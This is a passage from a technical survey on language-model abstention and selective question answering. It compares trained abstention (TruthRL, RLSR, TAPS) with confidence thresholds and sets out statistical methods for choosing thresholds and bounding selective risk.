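RLSR has the best AURC, although RLCR is much better calibrated. The methods have similar accuracy at full coverage, so most of RLSR's gain comes from how its confidence ranks the answers. On questions where all three trained models were right or all three were wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.37 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference was 0.06 for RLCR and 0.02 for accuracy-only training. When the models were trained on mathematics instead, RLSR's lead over RLCR was smaller, with an AURC of 0.24 against 0.26 on mathematics and 0.45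 against 0.47 elsewhere.

RLSR's poor calibration follows from its reward. With the other answers' places fixed, an answer with probability p of being right earns (2p − 1) × w on average, so the model gains by ranking answers above 50% as high as it can and those below 50% as low as it can. Over a whole batch, the best order is still by p, but the reward doesn't encourage the model to state 0.7 for an answer that is right 70% of the time. Developers who use RLSR therefore have to find the threshold by testing on graded questions, because they can't derive it from how harmful an error would be.

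The paper acknowledges this tension between calibration and selection, along with other limits. A lower AURC doesn't guarantee better coverage at the particular error rate a user needs. Ranking within a batch is an approximation, and cutting the batch from 48 questions to 16 worsened AURC on the other datasets from 0.41 to 0.48. RLSR needs answers that a program can check, which excludes open-ended writing and long conversations.

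A test on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, shows how little coverage may remain. The goal was 75% selective accuracy on 1,273 test questions, using a threshold chosen on 1,272 others. Accuracy-only training could not reach the goal at any threshold. RLSR answered only 3.0% of the test questions, with 78.9% accuracy. RLCR answered 1.4%, with 72.2% accuracy, which the paper counts as a failure. These percentages correspond to 30 right answers out of 38 for RLSR and 13 out of 18 for RLCR, so RLCR would have met the goal with one more right answer among its 18.

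## Comparing trained abstention with a confidence threshold

A developer can train a model to say "I don't know", or let it answer every question and then withhold the answers whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. Research on the two approaches has used different measures, and the systems rarely answer the same share of questions. Published results therefore seldom show which approach leads to better abstention.

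### Why single scores mislead

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses two imaginary models to illustrate the problem. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

| Score | Answers 5%, 99% right | Answers 80%, 90% right | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% | second |
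| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% | first |
| Right minus wrong | 4.9 points | 64 points | second |
| Selective accuracy | 99% | 90% | first |

The first three scores each implicitly assign a value to abstaining. The share of right answers counts an abstention as an error, the share of wrong answers counts it as a success, and the difference between the two shares places it halfway between. Selective accuracy excludes abstentions, so it doesn't show how much they reduce coverage.

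If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the first model scores 4.95 − 0.05L per 100 questions and the second scores 72 − 8L, so the second is the better choice when L is below about 8.4. But this doesn't show which model is better at abstaining. The second might also be 99% right if it returned only its most confident 5% of answers. And withholding half of its answers at random would cut its wrong answers from 8% to 4% of all questions, even though it wouldn't be distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

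### Comparing at matched coverage

The remedy is to compare the error rates of two systems when both answer the same share of questions. A trained model's coverage is hard to change after training, so the evaluator adjusts the threshold of the other system instead:

- Run the trained model on the test questions. Count the answers it returns, k, and the wrong ones among them, w. Its selective risk is w/k.
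- Have the other system answer every question, and keep the k answers with the highest selection scores. If several answers tie at the cutoff, choose among them at random.
- Compare the share of wrong answers in the two sets of k.

Finding the cutoff requires the scores but not the grades, so this step doesn't favour the thresholded system. It does give that system exactly the target coverage, whereas a threshold fixed in advance will give a somewhat different coverage on new questions. The result applies only at the trained model's coverage.

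Counting k requires a rule for identifying abstentions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. A grading model classed about 20% of the replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those did not declare the abstention in their first sentence. Counting only the replies that did would have raised measured coverage by almost 8 percentage points.

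### Splitting risk into two abilities

If two systems start from the same model and answer the same number of questions, the one with lower risk must have produced fewer wrong answers, withheld more of them, or both. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (the TAPS study, named after the method it proposes) expresses this as an exact formula.

Let the starting model get E of N questions wrong when it answers all of them. An abstention method then does some of the following:

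- It corrects F answers that were wrong.
- It spoils B answers that were right.
- It withholds W answers that were wrong.

The number of wrong answers that it returns is

E − (F − B) − W.

At coverage c, the system returns cN answers and withholds (1 − c)N. Dividing the expression by cN gives the risk:

risk = E/(cN) − (F − B)/(cN) − W/(cN).

The middle term, (F − B)/(cN), is the answering ability, the net number of corrections per returned answer. The distinguishing ability is W/((1 − c)N), the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong. Substituting it into the last term gives

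risk = E/(cN) − answering ability − ((1 − c)/c) × distinguishing ability.

In this example, the starting model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. Coverage is 70%, so every system below returns 700 answers and withholds 300.

| System | Wrong answers withheld | Net corrections | Wrong answers returned | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds at random | 120 | 0 | 280 | 40.0% |
| Applies a good threshold | 240 | 0 | 160 | 22.9% |
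| Withholds equally well and answers better | 240 | 35 | 125 | 17.9% |
| Withholds only wrong answers | 300 | 0 | 100 | 14.3% |

In the third row, the answering ability is 35/700 = 5% and the distinguishing ability is 240/300 = 80%. The formula gives 57.1 − 5.0 − 0.43 × 80 = 17.9%. A threshold on an unchanged model always has an answering ability of 0, because it can withhold answers but not improve them.

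The choice of which answers to withhold matters less as coverage c rises, because its effect on risk is scaled by (1 − c)/c. One extra point of distinguishing ability lowers risk by 4 points at 20% coverage, 0.43 points at 70%, and 0.11 points at 90%.

A trained model that abstains gives no answer to grade, so the formula uses the starting model's answer instead. If the model learns a fact in training but still abstains on the question, the formula counts the abstention as correct because the starting model got the question wrong. A model that has become both more knowledgeable and too cautious can therefore appear better than it is at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

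### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

The TAPS study applied this split to TruthRL, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. The models answered questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA without supporting documents. The study trained a separate model for each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, on 5,000 questions for PopQA and 10,000 for the other two.

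Different language models graded the answers in training and in the test. The test judge agreed with human grades on 91% of 300 outputs. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it rejected a correct answer. These errors were spread evenly over the untrained models, the accuracy-trained models and TruthRL, so they are unlikely to have favoured one approach.

The next table compares TruthRL with thresholds on the untrained models, with each threshold set to match TruthRL's coverage. The figures are averages over the nine combinations.

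| Method | Answering ability | Distinguishing ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |
| Threshold on average log-probability | 0% | 59.5% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 0% | 74.8% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 0% | 84.6% |

TruthRL seems to have learned a good deal about when to abstain if it is compared with a weak score such as average log-probability, but on average it is almost equal to semantic entropy, which needs no training. On TriviaQA, for example, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B got about 40% of the questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would give a distinguishing ability of 40%. Average log-probability reached 44%, TruthRL 86%, and semantic entropy 87%.

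TruthRL still had a lower mean risk than the semantic-entropy threshold, 26.9% against 31.3%. Its whole advantage came from answering more questions correctly, which lowered its risk by 5.1 points on average. Slightly worse choices about which answers to withhold raised its risk by about 0.7 points.

The exception was Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where TruthRL had a risk of 31.5%, compared with 28.5% for the untrained model with a threshold. TruthRL's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers was only one point lower than that of semantic entropy, but because its coverage was only 20%, this difference added about 4 points to its risk. Its better answers reduced the risk by only 1.2 points.

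### Training for accuracy, then applying a threshold

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer can train the model only to answer well, then use a confidence threshold to decide when it abstains. The TAPS study calls this "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". ASPIRE used the same order of steps in 2023, with soft prompts and much smaller models.

In TAPS, the developer trains the model with a binary reward, then fits a selection score to the trained model and sets a threshold. The best selection score overall was a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the response. The table gives mean risk over the nine combinations, with each row measured at the coverage of the trained method named in that row.

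| Trained method | Its own risk | Untrained model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |

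At the same coverage, R-Tuning and UCPO had a higher mean risk than the original model with a threshold on semantic entropy.

TruthRL is a stronger competitor. TAPS with a probe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its mean risk was 1.5 points lower, but this lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS won all nine comparisons by an average of 5.1 points. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL won 10 of 18 comparisons, and its mean risk was 0.3 points lower. On those two models, TruthRL did best on TriviaQA, where it won five of six comparisons, and worst on Natural Questions, where it won one of six.

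The 27 comparisons also overlap, because each of the nine combinations appears three times, once for each TruthRL reward. Averaging over the rewards leaves nine comparisons, of which TAPS wins five. Random variation in training may also be larger than the average gap. On PopQA, Llama had a risk of 38.8% when trained with an abstention reward of 0.5 and 27.9% when trained with a reward of 0, although coverage differed by only 2 points. The safer conclusion is that TAPS roughly matches TruthRL rather than beats it.

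Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination, and it lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with a threshold on the untrained model. But it often made Llama's own confidence signals much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe's AUROC changed less, probably because the experimenters fitted a new probe to the trained model. A developer who updates the answering model should therefore refit the score.

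### Changing how often the system answers

TAPS can change a trained model's coverage by moving the threshold, whereas TruthRL requires retraining with a different abstention reward r, which had little effect in these experiments. Changing r from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the threshold for answering from a 25% to a 75% chance of being right, but coverage varied by less than 5 points across the three rewards in eight of nine combinations. With Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, coverage even rose from 19.5% to 23.2% with a higher abstention reward.

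In a finer test on Qwen2.5-7B, the models answered nearly every question when an abstention earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. Raising the reward to −0.9 cut coverage sharply, although at that reward a model should still answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 5%. Further increases changed little.

One possible reason is a flaw that Che and colleagues found in GRPO, the training algorithm used here. When the model rarely answers a question, the size of the penalty stops mattering. The TAPS experiments sampled five responses per question, so this would apply to questions that the model answers less than about a fifth of the time. The study did not test this explanation.

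Other experiments have produced a wider range. Wei and colleagues' own TruthRL models, which were given retrieved documents, answered 66% to 85% of questions when trained with the same three rewards. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for a wrong answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Abstained | Wrong, share of all problems | Selective accuracy |
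|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 0% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | about 6% | 6.25% | about 93% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

So training can produce both bold and cautious models, but each setting needs its own training run. The same team also trained models on logic puzzles, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Penalties from 1 to 10 again gave useful models, but a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every puzzle.

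Training one model to read the penalty in its prompt and adjust how often it abstains would take less compute than training a separate model for each penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems, abstention rose with the stated penalty by only 8 points, compared with 34 points for the separate models.

Moon found a less consistent response in OLMo 3 7B, an open model that he trained with LoRA to follow a stated threshold. When trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Both versions were sensitive to prompt wording, however. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." raised the first version's coverage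 from 1% to more than 90%, and the second went back to answering 93% of questions.

A threshold outside the model cannot fail in this way, since raising it can only remove answers. On the same OLMo model, a threshold on calibrated P(True) scored higher than always abstaining at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, but not at 0.9.

### A trained selector on a frozen model

The TAPS study changes both the answers and the decision to return them. Terven and colleagues separated the two in experiments on Qwen3-14B. In one set, they compared ways of scoring answers that all came from the original model. In the other, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain.

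For the first set, one method was a P(True) filter calibrated on 500 graded TriviaQA answers. The other was a selector, a LoRA adapter trained to make the same judgement using 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 training questions. The adapter was active only for judging, so both methods scored identical answers.

A system answered if its estimated probability of being right exceeded a threshold τ, set to 0.65 or 0.85. A right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong answer lost τ, and an abstention earned 0. This is the scoring rule from the start of the subject with L = τ/(1 − τ), so a wrong answer lost 1.9 times as much as a right answer earned at τ = 0.65, and 5.7 times as much at τ = 0.85.

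The reinforcement-learning experiments had four variants. Variant A compared responses in groups of four and trained on each question at one threshold. Variant B used groups of eight. Variant C also showed each question at three thresholds. Variant D was like C, but the reward always used a threshold of 0.75, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. The table gives averages over the two test thresholds and, for trained systems, three training runs.

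| System | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | Natural Questions coverage | Natural Questions risk | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Variant A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.038 |
| Variant B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
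| Variant C | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Variant D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | none | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got a smaller share of them wrong. The average coverage is misleading because nearly all of the difference comes from the 0.85 threshold. There, the selector returned 20.9% of its answers, while the filter returned only 2 of 2,000 because its calibrated probabilities almost never went that high. The comparison at 0.65 is better evidence that the selector ranks answers better, because the two systems had almost the same coverage, 41% for the selector and 40.2% for the filter, and the selector's risk was 16.2%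 against 23.0%. The selector also had a higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, at 0.852 against 0.779.

The selector improved because it learned to assess questions and answers differently, not just because it had extra graded answers. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 grades to recalibrate the original P(True) score, the result was practically the same as the filter's.

The comparisons between the reinforcement-learning variants are inconclusive. The largest difference, between C and D, was 0.036 points per question, but its 99% interval included zero (−0.022 to 0.084), and D beat C in one of the three training runs. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 had little effect, lowering coverage by 2.0 points for C and 2.2 for D.

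Terven and colleagues also ran every system at six thresholds on a smaller set of 200 TriviaQA questions. At a threshold of 0.60, three systems happened to have almost equal coverage.

| System | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Variant D | 46.3% | 32.4% |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 46.5% | 22.6% |
| Selector | 45.7% | 16.1% |

At about 46% coverage, even the simple filter on the untrained model made far fewer errors than this trained model. But this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because each variant trained on only 504 questions, a quarter as many as the selector. Even so, a run took about 2 hours, compared with about 40 minutes for the selector.

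The reward also had a weakness, because raising the threshold has no effect when all eight responses to a question are answers rather than abstentions. A higher threshold lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, and the training algorithm cancels this change by comparing each response with the others in its group. The original model answered most questions, so many groups may have carried no information about the cost of an error.

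On Natural Questions, the selector's AUROC was again much higher than the filter's, 0.787 against 0.648, but it scored lower than a system that always abstains. Of the answers it returned, 54% were right at the 0.65 threshold and 66% at the 0.85 threshold, both well below the accuracy the scoring required. The selector was calibrated on TriviaQA, where the model could answer more of the questions. A partial human review of the grades raised the selector's average score to −0.004, still below zero.

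Raising the threshold would have been only a partial remedy. On 200 questions from Natural Questions, about 65% of the selector's answers were correct at a threshold of 0.75, enough to break even if the target is 65%. At a threshold of 0.90, about 62% were correct, though this figure is based on only 13 answers over three runs. A better AUROC over all answers therefore did not make the highest-confidence answers highly reliable.

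Moon reports the same problem between other datasets. When a P(True) threshold calibrated on TriviaQA was applied to PopQA at 0.75, the model answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than if it had always abstained.

### What may still favour trained abstention

A model trained to abstain needs no scoring step. It returns either an answer or "I don't know" as ordinary text, so anyone can use it without seeing its token probabilities or hidden states. Terven and colleagues' selector and filter both require another pass through a 14-billion-parameter model after each answer, and semantic entropy requires even more computation. For a developer who can read the hidden states, trained abstention saves little computation, because a probe uses almost none.

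Separating the score from the model also creates a risk. A TAPS model learns to answer everything, so if someone runs it without the threshold, users see every wrong answer. A model trained to abstain can do so without a threshold, but in Moon's results, one added sentence about brevity removed this protection.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, their separately trained models scored higher than a threshold on stated confidence whenever errors carried a penalty. This is the clearest published case for trained abstention, but stated confidence is often weak at telling right answers from wrong ones. To match the model trained with a penalty of 10, a threshold on the model trained without a penalty would have to place about three-quarters of that model's errors among the third of its answers with the lowest confidence scores. If the scores for right and wrong answers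 follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of about 0.81 would be enough. Semantic entropy and probes reach that level on TriviaQA, but the comparison did not include them, so it is unknown whether they would reach it on these problems.

Mohamadi and colleagues also use abstentions to decide when to ask another model. They start with the most cautious model and pass the problem to a less cautious one each time the reply is "I don't know". With all five models, this gave the right answer to 90.0% of the mathematics problems, using 1.58 queries on average. That is a modest gain over a single answer from the penalty-free model, which was right 88.6% of the time. Taking the most common of 16 answers from that model gave 91.1%. They did not compare their method with using a selection score to decide when to pass a problem on.

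A developer can also combine the approaches. The TAPS paper fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL returned on Qwen3-8B, then used it to withhold the least reliable ones. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination was sometimes better than TAPS at low coverage, but TAPS was better near the top of the coverage range that both could reach. On TriviaQA, there was little difference. The probe can only lower TruthRL's coverage, because there is no answer to score when the model abstains.

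The experiments leave important uses untested. The TAPS study covered models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions from memory, and Terven and colleagues tested one larger model on the same kind of task. Neither study gave its models retrieved documents, a setting where TruthRL had made far fewer errors than accuracy-only training. The studies also didn't test agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. A score computed on the final answer may come too late, because an agent that should have stopped may already have sent a message or changed a file. A model that has learned to stop might do better, but so might a threshold applied before each action.

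## Choosing a threshold and bounding the error rate

AUROC and AUACC average over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one, which the developer has to choose using a limited number of graded questions. The error rate on those questions is usually lower than the rate users will see, because the developer picked a threshold that performed well on them.

### The procedure

1. Set a target, either the highest acceptable selective risk or the cost of a wrong answer relative to a right one.
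2. Collect questions like those users will ask, ideally a random sample of real ones. Run the complete system on them and grade the answers.
3. Split the graded questions at random into a selection set and a checking set.
4. On the selection set, sort the answers by selection score and find the lowest threshold that meets the target with some room to spare.
5. Apply that one threshold to the checking set. Record the coverage, the number of wrong answers returned and an upper bound on the selective risk.

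Questions that share a passage or a conversation belong on the same side of the split. CoQA has about 16 questions per conversation, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. For the same reason, 160 answers from ten conversations contain much less information than 160 unrelated answers.

If the target is a cost, the cost rule gives the threshold, but only for a calibrated score. In *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, Zellinger and Thomson (2024) show how to calibrate a score with few examples. Language models' raw probabilities cluster near 1, which makes them hard to recalibrate with ordinary logistic regression. For multiple-choice questions, the method first replaces each probability p with ln(1/(1 − p)), which turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, and then fits the regression. Using only 50 graded MMLU questions, it cut the average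 gap between confidence and accuracy from 11.1 to 6.6 percentage points for the smallest Llama 3 model. That gap is still large next to a target of 5%, so the fifth step remains necessary.

### Why the observed error rate is not a guarantee

If a threshold has a true selective risk of 8%, a sample of 100 returned answers will contain five or fewer errors about 18% of the time. A developer who measures a 5% error rate on such a sample could easily have chosen a threshold whose true risk is 8%.

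To certify a limit on selective risk with 95% confidence, the observed result must have a probability below 5% if the true risk equals that limit. If the risk is 5%, the chance that 59 independent returned answers are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, but for 58 answers it is 5.1%. For one threshold fixed in advance, 59 returned answers without an error are therefore the fewest that certify a selective risk below 5% with 95% confidence.

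If there are errors, the upper bound b on the risk is the solution of

P(at most w errors among k answers, if the risk is b) = δ,

where w is the number of errors observed among the k returned answers and δ is the accepted chance of being misled, here 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Returned answers checked | Most errors allowed for a 5% limit | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
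| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 93 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 124 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 250 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

Only returned answers count. A system with 20% coverage needs about 300 graded questions to produce 59 of them.

The calculation fails if the developer tries many thresholds on the same questions and keeps the best, because each threshold has another chance to pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the number of answers needed, all of them correct, from 59 to 117. The developer can avoid the correction by choosing a threshold on one set of questions and checking only that threshold on another, but this leaves fewer questions for each step.

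### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv built the correction into a search, so that all the graded examples can serve both purposes. The developer supplies m graded examples, a target risk and δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the examples by selection score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the range still under consideration, which at first is the whole list.
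3. Count the errors among the examples at or above the threshold, and compute the upper bound using δ/k instead of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target, search the lower thresholds, which return more answers. Otherwise search the higher ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been k rounds, then output the last threshold and its bound.

For 1,000 examples, k is 10, so each round uses 0.5% when δ is 5%. Here is how the search might begin with a target of 10%.

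| Round | Answers returned | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper bound | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 40 | 8.0% | 11.6% | higher |
| 2 | 250 | 10 | 4.0% | 8.4% | lower |
| 3 | 375 | 22 | 5.9% | 9.7% | lower |

The first threshold fails although its observed risk is below 10%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on image classifiers with δ = 0.1%. In every experiment, the error rate on fresh images stayed below the reported bound. The margin shrinks as the number of examples grows. For a 2% target, the observed risk was 1.60% with about 5,000 examples from CIFAR-10 and 1.81% with about 25,000 from ImageNet. An ImageNet prediction counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's top five guesses. At this target, the ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, answered 59% of fresh images.

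The search relies on selective risk falling whenever the threshold rises, which is not guaranteed. As Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, the search may therefore miss the target. It may also end on a threshold that failed, in which case the reported bound is above the target. A developer can instead keep the lowest threshold that passed in any round, and abstain on every question if none passed.

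The proof's correction for testing multiple thresholds is also slightly too small. It accounts for k thresholds, but the results of earlier rounds determine which thresholds are tested later, so there were more than k candidates. Fixing a short list of thresholds before looking at the grades removes this problem.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead bound the probability that the model answers a question and gets it wrong, which Traub and colleagues call the generalized risk. Raising the threshold can never increase this probability, because withholding an answer can remove an error but not create one.

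That property allows a very simple rule. If the system returns w wrong answers on n graded questions, choose the lowest threshold for which

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. With 1,000 questions and α = 5%, the system may return 49 wrong answers.

The 1 added to w counts the next user's question as one that the system answers wrongly. Even with this error included, the rule keeps the share of errors among all n + 1 questions within α. If the n graded questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then the new question is as likely as any other to be one of the errors.

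The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of graded questions the developer might have drawn, so a particular set can still produce a threshold with a risk above 5%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that a conformal threshold also has a high-probability bound, but a looser one. With 1,000 questions and a 5% target, the risk is at most about 8.8% with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5% using the same formula (Hoeffding's inequality), the developer could accept an observed rate of only about 1.1%. Sharper formulas, including one close to the exact binomial calculation, allow a higher observed rate.

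The two kinds of error rate can be far apart. In each row below, the system receives 1,000 questions and returns 50 wrong answers.

| Coverage | Answers returned | Chance that a question yields a returned wrong answer | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 5% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 200 | 5% | 25% |

All three systems meet a conformal target of 5%, but a quarter of the answers that users read from the third system are wrong. An operator who has to limit total harm across all traffic may want to measure wrong answers as a share of all questions, but someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate among answered questions.

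Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro. They computed the selection score by sampling ten more answers and using the model itself to judge which ones matched its main answer. The method kept the error rate within its limit on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a dataset with many long answers. It abstained about as often as a method based on log-probability on TriviaQA, and less often on Temporal Sequences.

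Any such guarantee applies to the measured error rate, which can differ from the true one because grading is imperfect. In a hand check of 100 Temporal Sequences answers, word-overlap F1 gave the wrong grade for 45, recall for 13, and grading by the model, with a suitable cut-off, for four. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate from this that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, on average, so a certified rate of 5% could mean a true rate of up to 10%.

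### Three methods from 2026

Three recent papers try to bound selective risk itself for language models that answer questions. This is hard because conformal methods need a quantity that only falls as the threshold rises. One can rewrite the target "selective risk at most α" as a running total, in which each wrong answer returned adds 1 − α and each right one subtracts α. The target is met when the expected total is zero or less. With α = 15%, one wrong answer offsets 5.7 right ones. But the total moves both up and down as the threshold rises, so the conformal argument does not apply.

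| Method | Guarantee on selective risk | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-interval calibration | Below the target with probability 1 − δ, or no threshold is returned | Independent questions; thresholds fixed in advance |
| Asymptotic risk calibration | Below the target on average, as the number of graded questions grows without limit | Independent questions; coverage doesn't shrink to zero |
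| Stability-compensated thresholds | Below the target on average over sets of graded questions, once a safe starting threshold is certified with probability 1 − δ | Independent questions; separate certification data |

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) introduces confidence-interval calibration. The method computes an upper bound at each of K thresholds, using δ/K, and picks the threshold with the highest coverage among those that pass. This avoids the binary search. However, the experiments used every observed score as a threshold and did not divide δ by K. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction if it tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. Their algorithm continues after failures, so the theorem doesn't cover the published results.

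For each of seven models, the questions were randomly split into graded and test sets 100 times, with semantic entropy as the score. The choice of bound mattered at the strictest target error rate, 5%. On TriviaQA, Hoeffding's inequality gave no acceptable threshold in any split for six of the seven models, while the Clopper–Pearson bound gave one in every split for four models.

Lin and Dong (2026) use the running total in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*. They accept a threshold only if the total, plus a small correction, is at most zero at that threshold and at every stricter one, so a chance dip at one threshold is not enough to accept it. The next table gives coverage for both methods, using Clopper–Pearson for the first.

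| Method, model and dataset | 5% target | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 39.0% | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Confidence interval, Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.2% | 76.6% | 88.2% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Asymptotic, mean of two models, CoQA | 11.6% | 28.4% | 46.2% | 64.1% | 78.6% |
| Asymptotic, mean of two models, MedMCQA | 9.8% | 34.7% | 58.7% | 70.5% | 76.5% |

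CommonsenseQA and MedMCQA are multiple-choice sets, the second on medicine. The rows differ in models, scores and questions, so they don't rank the methods.

The TriviaQA row is probably too favourable. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference passed a cut-off, which gave Qwen2.5-7B an error rate of only 12.5%. In the TAPS study, a language-model judge marked about 40% of the same model's TriviaQA answers wrong. Sentence similarity may well accept "Vitamin C" when the correct answer is "Vitamin K", so a bound computed from such grades is weak evidence about the real error rate.

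In their results for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at a 5% target, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the mean test error in those 14 was 5.5%. A valid guarantee allows this because it limits how often a bad threshold appears among all possible sets of graded questions, including sets that yield no threshold. When most sets yield none, the few that do may be those on which the model happened to make unusually few errors. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps drawing new questions until a threshold passes.

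Lin and Dong's figures need even more caution. With Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, they report error rates of 19.1% at 50% coverage and 13.9% at 55.3% coverage, or 9.6 and 7.7 wrong answers per 100 questions. Both systems use the same ranking, so the larger set should contain nearly all the answers in the smaller one and cannot have fewer errors. At any target below about 50%, the printed rule would also abstain on every question unless several answers tied for the top score. The strictest threshold may return a single answer, which contributes at most α/n, too little to offset the correction of (1 − α)/(n + 1). The experiments probably used a different version of the rule.

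The trend with the number of graded questions is plausible. At a 15% target error on CoQA, increasing the number of graded questions from 100 to 1,500 raised coverage from 30.8% to 48.0% and reduced the share of splits in which test error exceeded the target from 26% to 12%. Lin and Dong state that their method gives no guarantee for a finite number of questions.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that the gap in the theory invalidates the guarantee claimed for an earlier rule, which chose the lowest threshold at which the running total was at most −1. They constructed a case with 25 graded questions and a 20% target in which the rule has an expected selective risk of 20.8%.

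The replacement method starts from a strict threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then lowers it by a limited number of places in the ranking. Suppose the safe threshold returns answers to 60% of questions with a risk of 6%, and the target risk is 20%. The margin is 0.60 × (0.20 − 0.06) = 0.084 per question. Each added answer reduces the total margin by at most 0.80, which happens if it is wrong. With about 1,000 graded questions, the system can therefore lower the threshold by about 1,000 × 0.084/0.80 = 105 places, adding up to 10.5 points of coverage, and still meet the target even if every added answer is wrong.

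| Dataset and model, 20% target | Earlier rule: coverage / error | Safe threshold: coverage / error | After lowering it: coverage / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% / 19.4% | 58.9% / 5.6% | 67.2% / 8.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96% / 16.0% | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% / 19.9% | 0.4% / 12.2% | 0.4% / 12.2% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% / 20.2% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% |

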